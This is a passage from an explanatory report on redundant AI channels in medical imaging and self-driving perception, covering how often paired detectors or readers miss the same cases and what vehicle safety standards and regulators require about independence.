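Across 1,760 double readings, second readers corrected 49% of the first readers' false alarms (193 of 394) but only 38% of their missed cancers (20 of 52). They missed the other 32 (62%), compared with 13 of the 316 cancers (4%) that the first readers had found. Because second readers could see the first readers' marks, these figures combine the effect of difficult cancers with the first readers' influence. The study could not separate the two because it had no group that read without the marks. The test set also had a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic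 would see, which may have made the radiologists more alert.

### Misleading cues in COVID-19 X-ray models

A radiologist and a program learn from different experience, but several programs trained on the same flawed images may not. This happened in 2020, when many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few X-rays of infected patients were available, so groups often took those from one public collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. Any difference between the two collections then predicted the disease, including the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the image borders and the patient's position. One popular set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, so a network could score well by telling adults from children.

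In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on collections assembled in this way. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. When the researchers used methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction, the highlighted areas included lettering and the edges of the image, far from the lungs. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Most of these models never reached patients, so they are evidence of how channels come to share a flaw, not of harm in clinics.

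Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Iteratively Pruned Deep Learning Ensembles for COVID-19 Detection in Chest X-rays*, combined several such models and reported 99% accuracy. Their images came from several public collections, including the one of young children. Wehbe and colleagues (2021) built another ensemble, DeepCOVID-XR, but used X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same group of US hospitals. On images from a hospital left out of training, it was right 83% of the time, about as often as experienced radiologists. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to what such a program can do. Careful selection of the images protected the second ensemble from the most obvious cues, which averaging more networks would not have done.

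Neither team tested whether disagreement between ensemble members could expose a misleading cue, as it sometimes could in the example of the dermatologists' rulers. A radiologist would be a more useful second channel against this flaw, because radiologists do not use the lettering on the film to diagnose pneumonia.

### More cancers found in screening trials

Results for people and AI working together are more favourable in large screening trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, which Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women in Stockholm. A panel discussed any mammogram that at least one of them had flagged. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. The AI therefore found 19 cancers that the two radiologists would have missed, so its misses cannot have completely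 overlapped with theirs.

The radiologists read without seeing the AI's output, so automation bias could affect only the panel discussion. The panels seem to have had the opposite bias. Sossavi and colleagues note later evidence from the trial that panels gave less weight to the AI's flags than to those of radiologists. They also report that replacing one radiologist with the AI increased the number of cases for discussion by 38%, which offsets some of the time saved.

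Sweden's MASAI trial is a better test of whether automation bias cancels the benefit, because radiologists could see the AI's marks. The bias did not cancel it, since screening with AI still found more cancers than standard screening. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is at least as important. It is also the closest a trial comes to counting joint failures, because an interval cancer is one that every channel missed or that was not yet visible. In later results, published in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that AI had made joint failures more common.

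RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a smaller experiment that also found a benefit. Twelve radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions, but their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change.

These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias because the two used very different mixes of cases. Suppose that AI marks raise the share of marked cancers that readers recall from 85% to 90%, while the absence of a mark lowers the share of unmarked cancers they recall from 50% to 30%. If the AI marks 90% of all cancers, overall sensitivity rises from 81.5% to 84%. If it marks only 70%, sensitivity falls from 74.5% to 72%. The two effects balance when it marks 80%. In the British eye-tracking experiment the AI marked 65% of the cancers, and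 in the 2004 experiment CAD marked a third, because the researchers deliberately included many failures. A good program in ordinary screening should miss a smaller share.

A screening programme can therefore find more cancers overall while giving women whose cancers the AI does not mark a worse chance of detection. The trials' headline figures do not show what happened to those women, and other research on AI in screening seldom describes them in much detail. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* and found that most reported AI errors only as counts of missed cancers and false alarms. One exception described seven cancers that an AI system had scored as low risk. Six appeared as masses with spiky edges in women with dense breast tissue, which can also hide a tumour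 from a radiologist.

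## What makes channels less likely to fail together?

No voting rule or threshold can recover a cancer that both the program and the radiologist missed. Designers can only try to make such cases rarer. They can train networks to differ, give them different views of the scene, choose members whose errors overlap less, or add a check that works differently. Training networks to differ requires nothing extra once they are in use, but its measured effect is small.

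### Training networks to differ

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten letters, with a penalty for shared mistakes. When one network misread a letter, the penalty grew with the probability the other gave the same wrong answer. With a mild penalty, the error correlation fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

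The paper defines joint accuracy in two ways, as the accuracy of the pair's combined answer and as the share of letters that at least one network reads correctly. The joint failure formula gives 93.5% for the second measure, so the gain in usable answers was probably less than one percentage point. The paper reports the two measures separately for groups of five networks.

| Penalty weight | Average error correlation | At least one network right | At least three right | Averaged answer right |
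|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 93% | 64% | 90% |

With a weight of 10, the networks covered slightly more letters between them, but majority voting and averaging both did slightly worse. With a weight of 100, one network's accuracy fell to 39%.

The penalty also had the least effect on the errors that are hardest to detect. A mild penalty cut the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07 among the eighth of the letters on which the pair was least confident, but left it at 1.0 among the eighth on which the pair was most confident.

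Larger networks respond even less well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from the relation

ensemble's loss = members' average loss − diversity,

where the loss is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Extra diversity helps only if it outweighs the harm to the members. In nearly 600 ensembles, rewarding diversity helped small networks but harmed large ones. Large networks give confident, correct answers to most inputs, and the only way to make the members differ on those inputs is to make some of them less right.

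Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing designs helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks differed less from one another. These results measure overall performance, but a carmaker might accept slightly lower average accuracy to get fewer joint misses. It would have to measure the joint misses directly to know whether this was worthwhile.

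### Different views and sensors

Giving the networks different inputs has a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated the same three-dimensional handwritten digit to a different angle for each of five networks and flattened it into an image. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.24 without any penalty. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, and the best one was right 82% of the time. Averaging their answers raised this to 89%, whereas it had barely helped when all five networks were given the same letter.

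This gain was partly due to the single networks' poor accuracy, which left more room for improvement. Their errors were also not independent, since at least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, compared with about 90% expected from independent networks of the same accuracy. Adding the penalty brought no further benefit. When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.24 means a second view can cut them only by a factor of about four.

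Real sensors differ in more than their angle. Cao and colleagues recorded detections on nuScenes that show how often a lidar detector finds objects that a camera detector misses. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Object | Camera misses | Both miss | Share of camera's misses that lidar finds | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.6% | 23.0% | 46% | 0.49 |
| Truck | 50.6% | 26.4% | 48% | 0.51 |
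| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 37.1% | 36% | 0.31 |
| Traffic cone | 53.0% | 38.7% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 46.0% | 29% | 0.31 |

Lidar helps least with small objects, which reflect few laser pulses and fill few pixels. The two detectors' errors are less correlated for pedestrians than for cars, but the detectors still miss many more pedestrians together because each is worse at finding them.

Cao and colleagues used these patterns to guide how heavily fusion networks rely on each sensor at each position around the vehicle. This raised the detection score by up to 1.3 points and took only two to three hours of computation on graphics processors. However, it can do little to help detect an object that left almost no trace in either sensor's data.

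Radar should add more diversity because it works in darkness and copes well with bad weather, but few published studies measure how often it misses the same objects as other sensors. *DeepFusion* (2022) shows examples from Bosch recordings in which a radar-only detector missed distant cars and partly hidden parked cars that a combined radar and camera detector found. In other scenes, adding a camera to lidar revealed heavily hidden cars that lidar alone had missed. On KITTI, *VaLID* (2024) found that camera models detected some objects that a lidar model had missed. These examples show that one sensor can make up for another, but not how often it does. Berk (2018) listed measuring the dependence between sensor technologies among the problems not yet fully solved.

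Different sensors can also share faults unrelated to weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list several that affect cameras, lidar and radar. Vibration can shift the sensors out of alignment with one another, so that the system places one pedestrian in two positions. A timing fault can pair a new camera image with an old lidar reading. Faults can also combine. For example, fog can weaken the lidar signal while a small misalignment prevents the system from matching the remaining signal to the camera image.

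*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. Engineers can search for uncovered conditions without waiting for them to occur on the road. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded sensor data, and *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests fusion systems against 16 kinds of corruption, including weather and sensor failure. Artificial faults can reveal a shared weakness, but they do not show how often it would arise in traffic.

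### Choosing members by their joint errors

A designer who already has several trained detectors can compare combinations of them on labelled images. Nagao and Machida define two measures for this. They first pool every real object in an image with every false detection. Then

coverage = 1 − share of these items that every detector gets wrong

certainty = 1 − share of these items that at least one detector gets wrong,

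with both shares averaged over all images. Coverage is thus the share of items that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. A false box from one detector counts as an item that the other got right by reporting nothing there.

Nagao and Machida claim that the reliability of any voting rule must lie between certainty and coverage. This holds for a rule that chooses among the detectors' answers, provided the system groups their boxes correctly, but not for every way of combining those answers.

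Averaging can beat the upper limit. Suppose two detectors give these probabilities for a pedestrian.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Second detector | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Averaging the outputs of two detectors can give the right class even when each detector chooses the wrong one. This can happen only when the detectors are unsure and wrong in different ways, so averaging does not help when they confidently make the same mistake.

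Box matching can break the lower limit. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 10 pixels wide, and two detectors draw boxes of the right size, one 3 pixels too far left and the other 3 pixels too far right. Each box has an IoU of 0.54 with the true box, so both detections count as correct. But their IoU with each other is only 0.25, so the system treats them as two different objects. A rule that requires both detectors to agree then discards a pedestrian that both detected.

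In the driving simulator, adding models raised coverage more than adding cameras did. One detector on one camera had a coverage of 80.6%. Adding a second camera 30 centimetres to the side raised this to 84.5%, and five cameras reached 90.3%. With only the original image, two models reached 90.4% and five reached 95.6%. The comparison puts the extra cameras at a disadvantage, because Nagao and Machida scored the boxes from those cameras against object positions in the central camera's image. A working system would first correct for each camera's position.

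High coverage did not guarantee good results after voting. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output with mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and gives its highest confidence to correct boxes. The pair with the best coverage, FCOS and SSD, scored 0.55 when either detector could report an object and 0.44 when both had to, while FCOS alone scored 0.57. The best combination, a vote among four models, scored 0.609, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, the best single model. Simple voting therefore achieved little of the improvement that the coverage figures suggest is possible, and the four-model vote needed four times the computation of a single model.

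Nagao and Machida advise choosing a third model that has low certainty with both existing ones, but their results do not always support this. YOLOv5n had lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, yet adding it gave a coverage of 93.7%, compared with 94.1% for YOLOv11n. Low certainty can mean that a model makes different errors or that it makes many. A detector that was always wrong would have a certainty of zero with every partner and add no coverage. Measuring the joint errors of the complete group is safer.

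Weighted voting gives better members more influence, which limits the damage from weak ones. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) weighted three networks by how dangerous their mistakes were. Reading a limit of 20 as 70 carried a penalty of ten points, a minor error one point, and a harmless confusion none. The safest network, EfficientNetB0, received a weight of 0.57, and the others 0.30 and 0.13. The table shows severe errors on two random halves of the same test set, each with 6,315 images.

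| Method | Severe errors, first half | Severe errors, second half |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 17 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 16 |
| Weighted vote on final answers | 16 | 16 |
| Average of probabilities | 14 | 15 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 11 | 14 |

The weighted average did best both times, but a difference of two errors could easily be due to chance. The weighted vote on final answers was hardly an ensemble, since a network with more than half the weight decides every case.

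Gao and colleagues report a much larger advantage for the ensembles on images altered slightly to fool the networks. Under a strong attack, EfficientNetB0 alone made 118 severe errors, the weighted vote made 62, and the weighted average made 48. But the weighted vote had matched EfficientNetB0 exactly on the second half of the unaltered images, and a vote that one network controls cannot do better than that network on the same images. The ensemble was therefore probably tested on different altered images than EfficientNetB0 was, so the result is weak evidence that voting protects against deliberate attacks.

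### Checks of a different kind

In every remedy so far, the members all do the same task. A check that does a different, usually simpler task can raise an alarm even when all the members agree.

A collision monitor, for example, can work without identifying objects. It divides the distance to whatever is in the vehicle's path by the closing speed, and brakes if the time to collision is too short. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle would reach a stationary object 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. The monitor can act even if every network has mistaken a person for a paper bag, or if the planner has predicted the wrong path for a bus. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, was a separate safeguard of this general kind. A collision monitor cannot react to something its own sensor does not register, and it would not brake for a stopped school bus in the next lane, because the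 bus is outside the vehicle's path.

Even a simple monitor needs testing on real hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues used lidar on an experimental golf cart to monitor the camera's blind spot and stop the cart if an obstacle came too close. In a small laboratory, the lidar missed an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance incorrectly, a problem that had not appeared in virtual tests. After the testers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart still braked much later than it should have based on the lidar data.

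The cart also sometimes stopped unnecessarily, because it misjudged an object at a safe distance as too close and a single brake command always brought it to a complete stop. The proposed fix was to wait for several brake commands in a row, which would prevent some false stops but delay real ones, as Uber's one-second delay did.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a new image with the training images instead of comparing the members' answers. It can warn about a scan from a new type of scanner even if five networks confidently agree on the diagnosis. It is much less useful against a shared labelling mistake. If annotators regularly left distant pedestrians unlabelled, a scene with a distant pedestrian still resembles the training images. The detector may also raise alarms about harmless differences, such as an unusual building. SelfOracle, one such detector, caught fewer failures than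 a five-network ensemble in Grewal and colleagues' driving simulator. Counting how many of the ensemble's missed failures it caught would better test its value as a second check.

Plausibility tests use facts about the physical world. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves less than 8 centimetres between frames at 20 frames per second, so a pedestrian on an open road cannot vanish from one frame to the next. If all four detectors lose the pedestrian, the system can keep the last known position and slow down. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar test between functions. The distance sensor should return a plausible distance when the camera network reports a car, and nothing when the network reports nothing.

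A failed test does not reveal which part is wrong, so the system needs a third source or a rule about which one to trust. A consistent mistake passes the test, as when four detectors all miss a pedestrian and the road plausibly appears empty. There is also little published evidence for such checks on complete systems. For instance, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) tested a monitor for camera and lidar perception on a model car in a laboratory and reported qualitative results without a detection rate.

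In a clinic, the different check can be a person who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which keeps automation bias out of the first reading. The clinic can then let the AI add findings but not remove them, so the reader's findings stay. This way the reader can catch a cancer that every network missed, even if the same misleading cue fooled them all. Some cases are still hard for both the reader and the software. The Stockholm radiologists read without the software, yet their misses overlapped with its misses. The method also requires a person to read every case in full, which is too slow for a vehicle at speed.

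### Reporting joint failures

Separate accuracy figures do not show whether any of these remedies worked. A developer should publish four counts for each pair of channels: both right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, and both wrong. Anyone can then calculate the conditional miss rate,

cases that both channels miss / cases that the first channel misses,

which is the share of the first channel's failures that the second repeats. The order matters. In Cao and colleagues' data, lidar missed 58% of the objects that the camera missed, while the camera missed 78% of those that lidar missed. Adding lidar to a camera would therefore recover a larger share of the misses than adding a camera to lidar.

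The developer should also break the rates down by condition, since an average can hide the cases that matter most. For example, lidar's overall conditional miss rate of 58% combines 28% within 10 metres and 76% beyond 50 metres. Obvious categories are weather, lighting, object type and speed for driving, and abnormality size, scanner type and patient group for diagnosis.

Joint failures are usually few, so each rate needs a confidence interval. In the Stockholm study, system C missed 7 of the 24 bleeds that the first reader missed, or 29% (95% interval about 15% to 49%). System B missed 88% (about 69% to 96%), so the difference between B and C is fairly clear. System A missed 75% (about 55% to 88%), and its interval overlaps widely with system B's. Even if a second channel repeated none of 30 failures, its true conditional miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

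These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but successive video frames are not. *Reliability assessment of multi-sensor perception system in automated driving functions* (Qiu, Bazan and colleagues, 2021) models the dependence between successive errors of one sensor and between the errors of different sensors. It is simpler to count each drive or patient as one case, as Patel and Jung did with recordings, but this widens the intervals.

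The same counts determine how much more testing a system needs. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculated the test driving needed for a group of sensors that fails when more than half of them are wrong. It found that such testing is feasible if the sensors' errors depend only weakly on one another. A developer who relies on this result needs evidence of weak dependence, which is expensive to collect when failures are rare.

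Finally, someone has to look for failures among the cases on which every channel agreed, which the Stockholm study did not do. Checking a random sample of these cases against a later scan or the patient's outcome would give at least an upper limit on how many failures the channels missed together.

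## What do vehicle standards and regulators ask of redundant perception?

Few vehicle rules would require a developer to count the cases that two channels both miss. How much a developer has to show depends on the kind of rule. Experts, mostly from industry, write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In Europe and Japan, which use type approval, an authority checks each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

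### Splitting a strict requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design, review and testing. A hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

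Suppose a driverless vehicle must detect a pedestrian in its path in time to stop. This requirement is rated ASIL D because a collision could kill, pedestrians are common in cities, and nobody in the vehicle can take over. Engineers may split the requirement between two channels instead of building one channel to that level. The standard allows D to become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. They might choose B and B, with a camera network in one channel and a lidar network in the other.

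Each channel must then be able to meet the original requirement by itself. A camera that finds only nearby pedestrians and a lidar that finds only distant ones would not qualify. The vehicle must also brake when either channel reports a pedestrian (the "any" rule). The component that applies this rule is not duplicated, so it stays at ASIL D, as does any later step that takes input from both channels. Several of the Cruise and Waymo recalls involved errors in such later steps.

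The split does not protect against the opposite hazard, hard braking for an object that is not there. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects an object, one channel's false detection is enough to cause this, so the engineer cannot split the requirement to prevent it. A vote among three channels, as in Mobileye's original proposal, protects against both hazards, but only if every pair of channels is independent enough.

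ISO 26262 permits a split only between sufficiently independent channels, and engineers check that independence with a dependent failure analysis. They look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which one channel's failure makes the other fail. For example, a faulty camera computer might flood the vehicle's data network and delay the lidar results. For each plausible link between the channels, the engineers must prevent the joint failure or control its effects, then verify that the measure works.

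The table adapts the standard's categories of shared cause to pedestrian detection. The questions about images and labels apply those categories to neural networks and are not the standard's wording.

| Possible link | Camera network and lidar network | Two camera networks trained on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Do both depend on one computer or power supply? | Do both run on one processor? |
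| Input | Do both rely on the same clock, map or calibration? | Do both read the same camera? |
| Surroundings | Can smoke or vibration affect both sensors? | Can dirt on one lens spoil both inputs? |
| Development | Did annotators label both datasets by the same rules? | Do both learn from the same images, labels or pretrained encoder? |
| Identical parts | Do both use the same software library? | Do both use the same network design? |

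The two camera networks are linked in nearly every row. Separate processors and cameras would remove some of the links, but both networks would still have learned from the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations of about 0.7 between such networks, so an engineer could not reasonably claim they are independent enough for the split. The pair would therefore have to meet ASIL D as a single channel. ISO 26262 gives a similar warning about duplicated software.

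Training each network on separate images would answer one of the questions, but it lowered the correlation only modestly in the same experiments. The standard sets no threshold for correlation, so the engineers have to argue that theirs is low enough, and an independent reviewer has to accept the argument.

### Harm without a fault

A camera network can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by such performance limits rather than by faults, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Two redundant channels can run on fully separate hardware, pass a fault analysis, and still both miss the same pedestrian.

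Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. They start from known weaknesses, such as a camera's sensitivity to glare, and from recorded driving, accident reports and tests. If low sun proves dangerous, they can improve the network, add a different type of sensor, or keep the vehicle off the road in those conditions. The standard does not require sensor diversity. Engineers must also estimate the remaining risk from dangerous scenes that nobody has yet identified.

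This search is especially valuable for redundant systems because joint failures concentrate in difficult conditions. In the earlier example, 1% of scenes have low sun, and each detector misses pedestrians in 10% of those. Suppose each detector also misses pedestrians in 0.1% of all other scenes, and that misses are again independent within each group.

| Per million scenes | In low sun | In other scenes | Share in low sun |
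|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by one particular detector | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| Missed by both | 100 | 1 | 99% |

If engineers find the low-sun problem and stop the vehicle from driving in those conditions, they remove half of each detector's misses but 99% of the joint misses. To do this, they must find a condition in which both channels fail. Testing the camera for glare and the lidar for spray separately might never reveal that both fail in heavy snow.

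### A specification for AI in vehicles

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to vehicle systems in general. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. It uses ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for weaknesses in performance. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

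According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their own project, a reasoned case that the AI is safe enough, with evidence for each step.

According to the published contents list, clause 8 covers these arguments, including the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Clause 9 covers safety requirements for AI, including requirements for managing uncertainty and the choice of metrics and thresholds. Clause 10 covers the choice of architecture and examples of protective measures. Another clause, on operation, includes validating and approving a model again after retraining, which would be the time to check whether an update has made two channels fail together more often.

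Annex G of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a part on "architectural redundancy", about three pages long, and another on calibration and uncertainty quantification. The final edition keeps an Annex G with the same title. In both versions the annex is "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A developer could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 without using an ensemble or a second sensor.

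If a developer uses an ensemble's disagreement as a warning, the specification can still apply, because it covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main task. The warning would then need its own safety requirement. For example, disagreement might have to exceed the threshold for at least 95% of the pedestrians that the combined answer misses. Such a requirement would be hard to meet. In the brain-scan study, all five monitoring networks agreed with 23% of the program's errors.

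### What a safety case must show about shared causes

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard gives long lists of topics that the argument has to address, but it doesn't prescribe a number of sensors or a maximum failure rate. An independent assessor checks the safety case. If the argument relies on redundancy, the developer has to justify the assumption that the channels are independent and consider causes that could make several of them fail at once.

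For a camera and a lidar, such an argument might look like this:

1. The vehicle brakes if either channel detects a pedestrian in its path.
2. The lidar detects at least 95% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, in each type of weather and lighting in which the vehicle may drive.
3. The channels share no training labels, computer or power supply.
4. The vehicle does not drive in heavy snow or smoke, which can defeat both.

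Step 2 is the claim that most needs measurement. Step 3 makes it more plausible but does not prove it. A safety case with only steps 1 and 3 would have the same gap as Mobileye's published argument.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold on the road. For example, vehicles could record each pedestrian that one channel detects and the other misses. A sudden rise in the camera's misses might reveal a faulty update. But the logs would omit any pedestrian that both channels missed, so people would still have to review a sample of the other recordings.

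ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems and on building a safety case. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Like UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 leaves the developer to argue that a particular design is safe enough.

### Approval in the European Union

The European rules have legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of automated driving systems in driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and in vehicles that park themselves. The EU's AI Act leaves most technical requirements for vehicles to separate laws like this one.

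A manufacturer must explain to the approval authority which design features keep the system safe. The regulation gives four examples: falling back to a partial system, redundancy with a separate system, diversity of systems that perform the same function, and removing or limiting automated driving. Redundancy and diversity are therefore optional, but a manufacturer that chooses a back-up or diverse system must explain how the vehicle switches to it, the "logic and level of redundancy", any built-in checks, and the limits of its effectiveness.

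An authority could use the last item to ask how often both channels miss the same pedestrian. But the item refers to a second means of providing performance "affected by the fault", and elsewhere the regulation classes missed detections as hazards "without system faults". A manufacturer could therefore argue that it only has to explain what happens when a sensor breaks. The authority could reply that the general duty to explain the design covers hazards with and without faults.

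The tests have a similar gap. Authorities must check how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, which can show whether the lidar takes over from a failed camera but not whether two working sensors both miss a person in fog. Authorities must also test some critical scenarios, such as an object that is difficult to detect, and these could expose a joint miss. But after 20 successful tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would still be almost 14%.

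The documentation rules reveal shared hardware better than shared training. If a diagram shows two functions as separate blocks but both run on one computer, the manufacturer must give them a single hardware identification, so an inspector can see that they could fail together. The rules do not require a comparable mark for two networks trained on the same images. The manufacturer must let the authority inspect its detailed safety analysis but may otherwise keep it confidential, so outside researchers may not learn of any joint failure counts in it.

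Some requirements affect ensembles indirectly, through timing. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. For a difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds. Five detectors that take 20 milliseconds each would use up the whole 0.1 seconds if they ran one after another. The pressure is less severe than this suggests, because the rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, and the system can start tracking it then. A deliberate one-second delay like Uber's would break the rule.

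The vehicle must meet these cut-in limits in all weather. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, it must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. The regulation applies such requirements to the vehicle as a whole, so a single very good channel could satisfy them. The manufacturer must also show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. Checking each scenario helps reveal a weakness that the channels share and that an average would hide, provided the scenarios include one where that weakness appears.

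The regulation is in force, but a separate EU rule has limited most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with automated parking, for which it adds tests. At speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour, the vehicle must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in positions such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the size of that object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The amendment does not change the rules on redundancy.

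### The United Nations rules

The UN's vehicle forum writes regulations that many countries adopt. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway and can prompt the driver to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. One annex on functional and operational safety names redundancy as a possible design feature, much as the later EU regulation does. The driver is a further channel, but a slow one, since a person who has not been watching the road needs several seconds to take over. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment adopted in June 2025 that restricts automatic lane changes, including those by heavy vehicles.

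In June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, a UN Regulation, is for countries that use type approval. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries that do not, such as the US. Both require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor may do so under the Global Technical Regulation.

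The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The Global Technical Regulation does not directly affect manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the US representative said at a January meeting that the government intended to publish the draft for public comment.

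The same meeting reports describe rules that rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global version does not depend on one fixed performance figure. This flexibility suits redundancy because an assessor can demand evidence that fits the particular channels, but two assessors could accept very different evidence of independence. Guidance on interpreting the rules should reduce such differences, but GlobalAutoRegs shows that the forum was still revising it in September 2026.

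A separate document on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system that needs to be validated and assessed again. For a redundant system, that should include testing the retrained model alongside the model it is paired with.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not prescribe sensors, models or redundancy. Most of the detail will come from later regulations, and the government said in 2025 that the full scheme would take effect in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving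 regulation*, describes the new UN rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, and expects them to help prepare the way for automated vehicles in the UK.

US federal law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers instead certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection but do not require redundant perception in automated vehicles. NHTSA's voluntary guidance from 2017 encouraged developers to include design redundancies to handle malfunctions. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

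The main federal control applies after a problem appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

But a recall happens only after somebody notices a defect. A fleet could therefore drive for years with a high error correlation between its channels, without breaking any federal rule, until it met conditions that exposed the problem. Type approval gives an authority the chance to ask about the correlation before the vehicles are on the road.

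### Is there a limit on error correlation?

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Redundancy or diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Optional, but a split requires sufficient independence |
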